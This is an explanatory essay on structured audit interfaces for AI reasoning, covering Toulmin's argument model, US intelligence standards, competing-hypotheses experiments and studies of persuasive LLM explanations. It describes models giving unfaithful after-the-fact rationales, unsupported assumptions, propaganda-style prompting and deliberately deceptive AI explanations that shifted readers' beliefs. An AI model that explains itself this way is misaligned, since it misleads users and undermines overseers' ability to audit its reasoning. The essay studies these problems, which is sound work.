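# Structured audit interfaces for AI reasoning: what separate fields for premises, assumptions, inferences, counter-views and uncertainty can and cannot guarantee

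## What a structured audit interface shows, and four things it might guarantee

A structured audit interface is a display that sets out the reasoning behind an AI system's answer in separate, labelled fields, so a person can read, check or edit one part at a time. The fields typically hold the facts behind the answer, the assumptions it relies on, the steps that lead to the conclusion, the case against that conclusion and the remaining doubt. Together the entries form a structured record. Most AI systems instead give a narrative explanation, an account of the reasoning in continuous prose. Philosophers and intelligence analysts divided arguments into labelled parts long before language models (programs that generate text from patterns learned in training) existed, but much of the present interest comes from a worry that these models write too well.

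A fluent paragraph can hide what it depends on. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports human ratings of 240 model outputs, from prompts that included decisions about whether to engage another ship or withdraw. On a five-point scale, the outputs averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and readiness for action, but only 2.43 for how openly they conveyed assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters agreed poorly (0.13 for openness, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so the average is imprecise. Their disagreement may be more informative than the average, because it shows that people who read the same text disagreed about whether it had stated its assumptions.

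In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read the prose explanations that four language models gave for 64 pairs of functions. Each pair contained a function with a memory bug and its repaired version. Between 19% and 34% of the answers, depending on the model, relied on claims about code or conventions that the model had not seen. One model called a function safe because of what it described as an accepted convention of the operating system. In prose, such a claim looks the same as the facts around it.

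### A van, in prose and in fields

Suppose a small firm needs a van for four years and asks an AI system whether to buy or lease. The narrative explanation might run:

> Buying is the better choice. The van costs $30,000, but you will get $12,000 back when you sell it after four years. With $2,400 of maintenance, buying comes to $20,400. The lease, which includes maintenance, is $450 a month for 48 months, or $21,600, so buying saves you $1,200.

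A structured record of the same reasoning might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Buy the van. |
| Premises | The price is $30,000 (dealer's quote). Maintenance costs $2,400 over four years (fixed-price service plan). The lease costs $450 a month for 48 months, maintenance included (lease offer). |
| Assumption | The van will resell for $12,000 after four years. |
| Inferences | (1) Price plus maintenance less resale: $30,000 + $2,400 − $12,000 = $20,400. (2) Lease payments: 48 × $450 = $21,600. (3) On these figures buying costs $1,200 less, so buy. |
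| Counter-view | Leasing fixes the cost in advance and leaves the risk of a poor resale price with the leasing company. |
| Uncertainty | The resale price is the least certain figure. On these costs, the advice flips if it falls below $10,800. |
| Stance disclosure | The system favours buying. It has no instruction to argue for either option. |

A premise is a statement offered as fact, whose source a reader can ask for. An assumption is a statement that the conclusion needs but the record doesn't sufficiently support. Whether a statement is a premise or an assumption depends on the evidence. If the dealer signed a promise to buy the van back at $12,000, the resale price would change from an assumption to a premise. An inference is a step from premises and assumptions to a further statement. A counter-view is the strongest stated case against the conclusion, or a rival conclusion. The uncertainty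 field covers how far the conclusion could be wrong and what would change it.

Stance disclosure differs a little from the rest because it concerns the author of the argument. It states which conclusion the system favours or has instructions to argue for. If a dealership had set up the assistant and told it to sell vans, a sensible reader would want to know that, even if every figure in the table stayed the same.

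The prose version states the $12,000 resale price as confidently as the dealer's quote. The table lists it separately in the assumption field, so a reader who knows the second-hand market can go straight to it. Buying and leasing cost the same when $32,400 − R = $21,600, so the break-even resale price, R, is $10,800. A resale price only 10% lower than the one assumed therefore eliminates the advantage of buying.

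### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The fields have a precursor in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Logicians since Aristotle had divided an argument into two premises and a conclusion. Toulmin thought these categories were too few. He took the law courts as his model, where testimony about events, interpretation of a statute and a claim to exemption serve different purposes. He imagined a person who makes a claim and is then challenged. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the person answers with data. If the challenger accepts the data but asks "How do you get there?", more facts will not help. The person has to give a general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim, which Toulmin called a warrant.

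In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out all six parts of the argument. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is the relevant statutes. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which marks how strongly the warrant supports the claim. The rebuttal lists the exceptions: Harry's parents might have been aliens, or he might have become an American.

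Toulmin's data correspond to premises, and his qualifier to the uncertainty field. A warrant makes an inference legitimate. The counter-view corresponds only loosely to the rebuttal, since a rebuttal names exceptional conditions while a counter-view may argue for another conclusion. Toulmin has no separate place for assumptions, but his remark that "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly" suggests that many of them are unstated warrants. The van record has an implicit warrant that the firm should take whichever option costs less. A firm short of cash this year might reject it.

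Toulmin's treatment of exceptions also long remained relevant in computer science. Verheij recounts that from the 1980s, AI researchers studied logics in which new information can force a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion. For example, learning that Harry's parents were aliens overturns the presumption about his nationality, although he was still born in Bermuda and the general rule still stands.

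### Who writes the record

Toulmin's challenger questions a person who can respond. With an AI system, the same language model usually writes both the answer and the record, so whatever caused an error in the answer is likely to affect the record too.

The record is distinct from the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers first prompted models to work through a problem in steps, and developers later trained "reasoning models" to do so by default. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits the discovery of the prompting technique to work published in 2021 and 2022. In reasoning models, the intermediate text can be a working part of the computation, because the model reads what it has already written as it continues, but the paper describes these traces as incomplete representations of the reasoning. When an ordinary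 model writes out its steps because a prompt asked for them, the text is subject to the same pressure to look helpful as any other output.

Readers often do not see the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of developer documentation from 2025, a different model writes the summary that users see, and the model that did the thinking never sees that summary. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default and shows a summary on request. So a person who reads "the model's reasoning" may be reading another model's summary of it. A structured record could come from the chain of thought, from such a summary, or from a fresh request to explain the answer, and the table would look the same in each case.

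### Choices in the design

Designers of these interfaces have to settle several things, and the choices affect what a reader can check.

One choice is whether to impose a fixed schema, meaning a list of required fields and the type of content each may hold, or to let the model choose its own headings. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's response always follow a schema the developer supplies, so that no required field is missing. An older setting, JSON mode, produces output in a valid data format but, as OpenAI notes, does not ensure that it matches the schema. Fixed fields let software find and compare entries, but they take work to design. Hu and colleagues built theirs around the states of a piece of computer memory (unallocated, allocated, freed), and each new class of bug needs its own states and rules. A more general scheme applies to more problems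 but specifies less about each one. For example, *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) labels each step of an explanation as planning, fact, reasoning, conclusion or answer, which suits almost any problem.

It also matters when the model writes the record. In *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a method for mathematical problems, the model writes it before the answer. The model is told not to solve the problem yet, but to list what a solution would require and label each item as given, inferred or missing. A validator then accepts or rejects each item. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, instead trained a small model to write its record while it works. Every step has a name, inputs and outputs, in a notation that resembles Python, although no computer executes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives a simpler example,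 in which the model solving an equation must list its steps before the final answer. A record written after the answer is the easiest to add to an existing system, but it is also the most open to suspicion, because the conclusion is already fixed and the model only has to find support for it.

An interface may be read-only or editable. If a reader of the van record changes the resale price to $10,000, the cost of buying should rise to $22,400 and the advice should switch to leasing. Both changes happen at once if software does the calculations. If the fields hold only text, the system has to send the edit back to the model for a new answer, and the reader then has to check a new record.

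Entries may or may not link to sources. In the table, "dealer's quote" is only a label unless the reader can open the quote. For code, the link can be a line number, which makes checking quick.

Finally, something other than the answering model can fill in or examine the record. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) adds an audit of an AI agent's reasoning before the agent acts (an agent is a model that takes actions through software tools). The auditor examines the stated assumptions, intermediate facts and admissible evidence, and records its findings in a fixed schema. This check is useful, but it is less independent than an outside accountant's audit. *RAudit* (2026) presents a protocol in which one language model audits another's reasoning, and warns that the auditing model may bring its own biases.

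### The loan

The firm in the example does not have $30,000, so it must borrow the whole price at 5% simple interest and repay it at the end of the four years. The interest is $30,000 × 0.05 × 4 = $6,000. This raises the cost of buying to $26,400, compared with $21,600 for the lease, so the right advice is to lease, which saves $4,800.

Every premise in the record was true, the sums were right, and the advice followed from the figures listed. The warning about the resale price was also accurate "on these costs", but the costs left out the loan. With the loan included, the van would have to sell for more than $16,800, not $10,800, for buying to be the better choice. Even if it sold for exactly $12,000, as assumed, a careful reader who checked every row would have become more confident in the wrong decision.

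A strict logician could fairly object that the third inference was never valid, because it also needs the statement that no other cost separates the two options. The fault can be recorded as either a bad inference or a missing assumption. Calling it an omission is more useful because every practical recommendation depends on countless such statements (nobody will steal the van, the firm will still exist in four years), and no record could hold them all. A missing statement matters if it is material, meaning that including it would change the conclusion or how far a reader should trust it.

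The van record therefore did well in some respects and failed in another, so calling it simply "good" or "auditable" would be a mistake. Such a record might guarantee any of four separate things: form, correctness, faithfulness and completeness.

**Form** means that the required fields are present and filled in, as they are in the van record. Software can check form from the record alone, and can often enforce it while the model is writing. Even on technical material, five of the six models tested by Hu and colleagues produced well-formed records at least 97.2% of the time, while the sixth failed on about a quarter of its attempts. But form is a weak requirement, because a counter-view field containing "none known" satisfies it.

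**Correctness** means that the entries are true and the steps hold. A well-formed record can lack it. *RAudit* describes records with correct syntax, clearly identified variables and coherent argument that still contained the same biased conclusions as before. A right answer doesn't imply correct entries either. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model rightly reported that a program used a piece of memory after releasing it, but picked the wrong line because it trusted an outdated comment and mistook a harmless function for the one that released the memory. Across their whole test, each type of flaw was about as common behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones, differing by at most five percentage points. They counted the flaws with their own auditing tool, so the comparison leaves out the flaws that tool misses.

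Software can check one part of correctness from the record alone, which is whether the entries agree with each other. For example, it can redo the sums in the van table. Hu and colleagues tested their tool by planting known errors in records, and it caught every reference to an execution path that the record had not declared and every verdict that contradicted the record's own findings. The record alone can't show whether a premise is true, so someone has to open the dealer's quote to check the price in the table.

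Unsupported assumptions are even harder to detect, because recognising one takes judgement about meaning. Hu and colleagues used language models to find them, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 caught between 20% and 47% of the planted assumptions, depending on the type of bug. Mistral Large caught at least 90%, but also reported unsupported assumptions in up to 12% of the records where the planted error was of a different kind. Hu and colleagues do not yet consider the check reliable.

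**Faithfulness** is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose two systems print the same van table. One reached its advice by doing the sums, while the other chose buying because of a general preference for ownership learned from its training text, then added the sums as an explanation. Neither a reader nor a program can tell the systems apart from the table alone. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model itself, such as changing its input and observing whether its answer and stated reasons change together.

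The literature does not always distinguish this property from persuasiveness. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) surveyed 258 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. They note that some researchers count an output as reasoning only if the model followed its stated steps, while others go by how convincing people find the output. Leng and colleagues likewise present their audits as a way to investigate faithfulness, but the audits establish whether the written steps follow a prescribed procedure. In one medical task that used formulas, 49% of cases failed a check on the written arithmetic, yet the final answers were just as accurate in those cases (84%) as in the others (83%). The answers may not have depended on the arithmetic shown, but rounding probably explains much of the result, since the check required exact equality and the scoring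 of answers allowed a tolerance.

**Completeness** is the absence of material omissions, judged against a list of what should be there. The van record lacked this, and a general instruction to look for gaps would not have helped much. *Reasoning Consensus* has a judging model check whether the facts in an explanation come from the problem, whether each inference follows, and whether the steps reach the answer without unexplained jumps. The van record passes all three checks, because the problem as stated never mentioned the loan and leaving it out creates no visible jump. The method in *Audit-of-Understanding* might have done better if the model had listed "how the firm will pay" and marked it as missing, but the validator examines only the items the model lists.

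Software can check completeness when it has a list to check against. Leng and colleagues studied medical scores that a model calculates by applying a set of rules to a patient's notes. They compared the number of rules in the record with the number of steps that evaluated a rule. The counts differed in 14% of cases, and the final answer was right in 21% of those cases, compared with 47% of the cases where the counts matched. The check needs only the record, because the model copies the rules into it at the start. It would therefore pass a record that left out a rule, as long as the model evaluated every rule it did copy.

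Hu and colleagues took their list from outside the record, using software to extract the relevant variables and memory operations from the program itself. Even then, the check caught only 53% to 68% of the errors they planted in that part of the record, partly because some operations are not visible in a short excerpt of code. A firm choosing a van has no source code to extract a list from, so the nearest equivalent is a checklist of vehicle costs that includes finance, written by someone who has bought a vehicle before.

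## Intelligence reports that separate evidence, assumptions and alternatives

Intelligence Community Directive 203 lists what US intelligence agencies should include in their analytic reports, and reviewers grade finished reports against it. The directive is nearly two decades old, and people did the reasoning for most of that time, so it provides a long record of what happens when an institution makes its writers separate evidence, assumptions and alternatives.

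The rules followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which both exposed serious intelligence failures. In 2004 Congress passed a law that made a new body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), responsible for the quality of the agencies' reports. The ODNI issued the first version of the directive in June 2007 and replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments cover yearly training and the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 203 in April 2026. Later that year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts to follow the directive when they assess an army's resolve.

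### What the directive requires

Analysts have to distinguish sourced information from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the evidence, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the report should also name indicators, observable events that would change the judgement. For the van, an analyst would state the $12,000 resale price, add that the advice reverses if the price is below $10,800, and suggest watching the price of four-year-old vans.

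The directive divides uncertainty into likelihood and confidence, which everyday speech tends to run together. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence depends on how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst might think it likely that the van will fetch more than $10,800, but have low confidence in that estimate because it comes from a single advertisement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and they have to take their words for likelihood from a fixed scale:

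| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

It is unclear how closely analysts follow this scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The writer also recalls analysts often using "likely" and "unlikely", which are on the scale, so they may use the words without thinking of the numbers.

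Reports should also assess plausible alternative explanations, their likelihood and the assumptions behind them. This matters most when a judgement is very uncertain, or when an improbable event would have grave results. If two agencies disagree significantly, they should tell their readers. The directive has no equivalent of stance disclosure, because it forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to support a policy.

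An analyst can meet all these requirements in continuous prose, without separate boxes, as long as the wording shows which statements are judgements. A phrase such as "we assess that" is enough, but it is easy to delete.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies produced a classified estimate within weeks, and in October they released an unclassified version known as the White Paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in a 511-page report published in July 2004. Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* gives the committee's main examples:

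| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no mention of how little information there was |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Drones | Probably intended to deliver biological agents, but the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees in a footnote | The footnote is gone |
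| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same methods, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Committee staff asked why phrases such as "we assess" had disappeared. Officials replied that they had removed them "purely for stylistic reasons", because "we" no longer fitted a White Paper that would represent the whole government. If that is true, an editor could have turned judgements into statements of fact without intending to deceive anyone. But style doesn't explain the missing footnote or the added reference to a threat to the US homeland. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous.

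Officials started work on the White Paper in May 2002, before anyone asked for the estimate, and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, points to a draft from July. Some of the public wording may therefore never have had the caveats, rather than losing them when the estimate was summarized.

Dissents disappeared from other documents too. The State Department's intelligence bureau had disputed reports of an Iraqi uranium deal. Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* notes that some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes, left out the bureau's dissent.

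The classified version was more candid, but it was still wrong. According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the committee found that the estimate's conclusions were overstated or not supported by the underlying reporting. A careful reader could have seen from the caveat about the stockpile where to ask for more evidence, but the caveat did not keep the analysts from reaching a confident conclusion about weapons that nobody has found.

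The current directive covers both faults in the White Paper's wording by requiring analysts to mark judgements as judgements and report serious disagreements. But it governs the agencies' reports, not what a speechwriter takes from them. President Bush cited the drones in a televised speech that same October.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysts can also go wrong before they write anything, by settling on an explanation early and then collecting support for it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, proposed a remedy in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), lays out the evidence for and against every explanation in one table. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe a later version with eight steps:

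1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Go along each row and mark the item consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (NA) for each hypothesis. Use a double mark for a particularly compelling item, and note any assumption behind a mark.
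4. Consider how diagnostic each item is, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. Delete the rows that don't separate them, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. Add up the I marks in each column and ignore the C marks. The hypothesis with the fewest I marks is tentatively the most likely, and the one with the most is the least likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or had another meaning.
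7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and explain why the others were rejected.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion, and events that would undermine it.

The method ignores the C ("consistent") marks because evidence for a favourite explanation often fits its rivals just as well. An analyst who counts only supporting facts can keep finding more of them. Counting contradictions avoids this problem, but it can give a weak contradiction the same weight as a strong one.

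Suppose an army is gathering near a border, either for an exercise (H1) or to prepare an attack (H2). Before looking at the evidence, the analyst thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the item if H1 is true divided by its probability if H2 is true. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | H1: exercise | H2: attack | Likelihood ratio |
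|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has announced an exercise | I | C | 0.8 |
| Commanders have cancelled leave | I | C | 0.8 |
| Convoys are moving at night | I | C | 0.8 |
| There are no field hospitals near the border | C | I | 10 |
| **Number of I marks** | **3** | **1** | |

On a count of the marks, the attack is more likely. But the first three items barely separate the hypotheses, since each is only slightly more probable before an attack than during an exercise. The missing hospitals are ten times as probable in an exercise. If the items are independent of each other under each hypothesis, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) says to multiply the ratios:

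0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.12

The odds are 5.12 to 1 in favour of an exercise, a probability of about 84%.

Defenders of ACH can reply that this analyst skipped step 4. Analysts are supposed to weigh how diagnostic each item is, and one who deleted the three weak rows would correctly favour the exercise.

I think this reply is only partly successful.

Deleting the weak rows works here because there are only three. With eleven, the odds of an exercise would be 0.8¹¹ × 10, or about 0.86 to 1, making the attack slightly more likely, but an analyst who deleted them would still favour the exercise. Weighting the marks doesn't reliably help either. Under the scoring rules that Dhami and colleagues describe, a double mark counts as 2 points, or 2.8 with high credibility. The three single marks against the exercise add up to 3, so the attack stays ahead unless the analyst also marks down the weak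 items. The method gives no criterion for how diagnostic an item is, so the analyst is left to make the hardest judgement.

The matrix can't show that a hypothesis is missing either. If the army is there to put pressure on negotiators, both hypotheses in the matrix are wrong, and no pattern of marks will show it. Engineers have the same problem when a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, is missing a branch.

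### Testing ACH on analysts

The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) calls Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this. Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 trainees at a UK intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it on a problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

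The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common each of 12 features (such as speaking a certain language) was within it, and which of those features the man had. If the features are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

ACH made almost no difference to whether analysts chose the right tribe. Nine of the 25 who used it picked Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only one analyst in the ACH group ranked all four tribes correctly, compared with two of the 16 others who ranked them.

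Each analyst also gave a probability for each tribe. These should add up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average error per probability was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, while random answers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against. The result doesn't establish that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. The researchers published the choices and the probabilities in separate papers, which should count as one experiment because both came from the same analysts.

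Following ACH more strictly would not have given the trained analysts the right ranking, even though most of them departed from the method. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Suppose an analyst follows the rule and marks a feature of the man as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of that tribe share it. On the task's figures, Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie with five marks each, and Dengo, the second most likely tribe, comes last with seven. Ties were also common in the analysts' actual rankings, where 20 of the 25 ACH analysts gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with three of the 16 others.

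The correct answer also depended on the sizes of the tribes, which ACH has no step for considering. Only three analysts in the ACH group used this information, compared with 13 in the other group. Without it, even a perfect calculation from the 12 features gives the wrong ranking, with Acanda first at 36% and Conda second at 33%. The task thus exposed a known weakness of ACH, which might have done better on a problem whose hypotheses started out equally likely.

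It is also disputed whether results from such a tidy puzzle apply to real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help when all the hypotheses and evidence are supplied, there is no reason to expect it to help with murkier problems. But it might help more with those problems, because a table may be most useful when there is too much material to hold in mind. Their experiment can't settle this, since its 12 features fit on one page.

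Earlier studies are also inconclusive. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience in analysis. Other tests used students or junior engineers, and some lacked a suitable comparison group.

### What the matrix leaves for a reviewer

ACH did change how the analysts worked. Of the 25 who used it, 23 listed all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one in the other group. They were also much better at rating how useful each feature was, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But within the ACH group, analysts who were better at rating the features were hardly more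 accurate about the tribes.

These differences matter to someone who checks the work later. The researchers could compare the final conclusion with the working for all 25 ACH analysts, but for only 16 of the others. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while all 16 of the others reached one that matched their working. Those nine matrices did not accurately show how the analysts had decided, but a reviewer could at least see the mismatch and ask about it.

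Explicit probabilities also let someone else correct a judgement arithmetically, which a paragraph that only called Conda the best fit would not allow. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Much of the gain from averaging was mechanical, since random answers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

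More detailed fields may also make reasoning easier to check. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of 20 students by Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015), who added premises and critical questions to ACH. Students using the expanded version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was more repeatable. It is unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

Directive 203 relies on this kind of later review. Every agency must evaluate its reports against the standards, and the ODNI examines hundreds of finished reports from across agencies. The quality of the grades is less clear. van Gelder (2019) asks whether the ODNI's rating scale is reliable and valid, and notes that the document describing it doesn't appear to be public.

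Even experienced reviewers using the same standards can disagree about whether a report meets them. In 2026 the CIA decided to retract or revise 19 reports, saying that this would remove bias and restore objectivity. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer examines the three reports that the agency posted and finds clear judgements, cited reporting and no policy advocacy.

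Reports are even harder to review when no analyst wrote them. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* applies the directive to AI-generated intelligence summaries. A reviewer could ask an analyst which source supported a sentence, or why they had rejected another explanation. A generated summary can have the same headings and the same phrases, such as "we assess with moderate confidence", without any record of which source supports which sentence. The article argues that this is a problem but doesn't measure how often it happens.

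A field for missing evidence can help if the writer fills it in honestly. *R0052/2026-03-31/C001* (2026), an apparently AI-written record on a personal website, checks a claim about how many tradecraft standards Directive 203 contains. Under missing evidence, it reports that the directive's PDF would not open and rates the effect as low because secondary sources agree that there are nine standards. That count is correct, and readers who doubt it can see which document to check.

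## How narrative explanations and stated confidence change readers' decisions

A reviewer at an intelligence agency grades a report against a list of standards. Most people who read an AI system's explanation have no such list and must decide immediately whether to follow the advice. Researchers have run several experiments on such readers. Most of these experiments tested continuous prose, which provides a baseline for structured records, and fewer tested whether structured records do better.

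### Plain, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people from an online panel to make 20 predictions each with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year, from facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. Earlier studies had shown that chatbots can shift people's opinions, but these tasks have right answers, so the researchers could measure whether decisions got better or worse.

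All participants saw the facts in a table, along with the model's prediction. A quarter of them got nothing more. The rest also got a narrative explanation, and the researchers varied its tone by changing the last line of the prompt. The neutral version asked for an explanation, the persuasive version asked for "a persuasive style", and the extreme version asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage participants from skipping it.

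One case was a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week. The model predicted a high income, and its neutral explanation accounted for the short hours by saying that executive jobs often come with bonuses and stock options. The table of facts listed her capital gains but no bonuses or stock options, so a structured record would have had to list that extra pay as an assumption. The extreme version called the short hours "a strategic choice". The neutral explanation was a numbered list with headings, but the headings were the topics of the evidence (occupation, education and so on). No group saw separate fields for premises, assumptions or counter-views, so the experiment documents a problem with narratives but does not test whether such fields would fix it.

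The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but average accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time.

Reliance, the share of the model's predictions that people followed, was higher with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with the persuasive version was of borderline significance, and it seemed to shrink with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the style unconvincing.

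It may seem odd that people followed a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If people follow a share *c* of its right predictions and a share *w* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × (1 − *w*)

Suppose that people who see only the prediction follow 85% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, which makes them accurate 71.5% of the time. If an explanation raises these shares to 88% and 67%, accuracy is still 71.5%. Accuracy stays level only if reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. These shares are invented, but in the study's exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions also rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People with explanations were therefore worse at telling the two apart.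 It is also possible that accuracy improved by a point or two and the experiment was too small to detect it.

Two other exploratory results are less certain. People who read the extreme version took much longer to answer once the text had finished appearing, although their times varied widely. About 30% of people in the prediction-only and neutral groups were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

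*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar effect with different tasks. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This is indirect evidence for structured records, since a premise field provides a place for sources and separate entries make contradictions easier to spot.

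GPT-4o is no longer a current model, but Marusich and colleagues also ran the same prompts through the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the new explanations were scored by software for persuasive language, the pattern across the three styles was broadly similar. No participants read these explanations, so it is unknown whether they would have the same effect.

### Convincing explanations and false ones

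People like narrative explanations. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 explained another program's predictions by turning SHAP values, which estimate how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, into stories of at most eight sentences. In a survey, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time, and 36 data scientists found them convincing 77.8% of the time. Five data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions, and one described them as "postulating beyond the facts".

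Another 68 people took a test on decisions about loans, once with the stories and once with charts of the SHAP values:

| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% right | 33.8% right |
| Say how a change in two inputs would affect the decision | 64.7% right | 48.5% right |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% right | 61.7% right |
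| Make your own credit decision | 44.1% agreed with the program | 44.1% agreed with the program |

The stories clearly helped with the first two questions, but the difference on the third could be chance. They didn't change how often people agreed with the program. This doesn't contradict the rise in reliance that Marusich and colleagues found, because both conditions here included an explanation, and each person made only one credit decision with each format.

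A convincing story can also get the facts wrong. In one printed example, a story explains why the program turned down a loan applicant. It describes him as living in his own house, but his data list his housing as "rent". A reader who saw only the story would have no reason to question this. If a structured record linked each premise to the application form, the reader could find the mistake in seconds.

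*How good is my story?* (2024), a follow-up on these narratives, separates how convincing an explanation is from how accurately it describes the program. To check accuracy, a second language model extracts the story's claims, in effect turning the prose back into fields, and researchers compare those claims with the SHAP table. This check assumes that the SHAP table describes the program correctly.

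Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 news headlines each. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong, and could then revise their rating. About half saw only a label, such as "This is false". The others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

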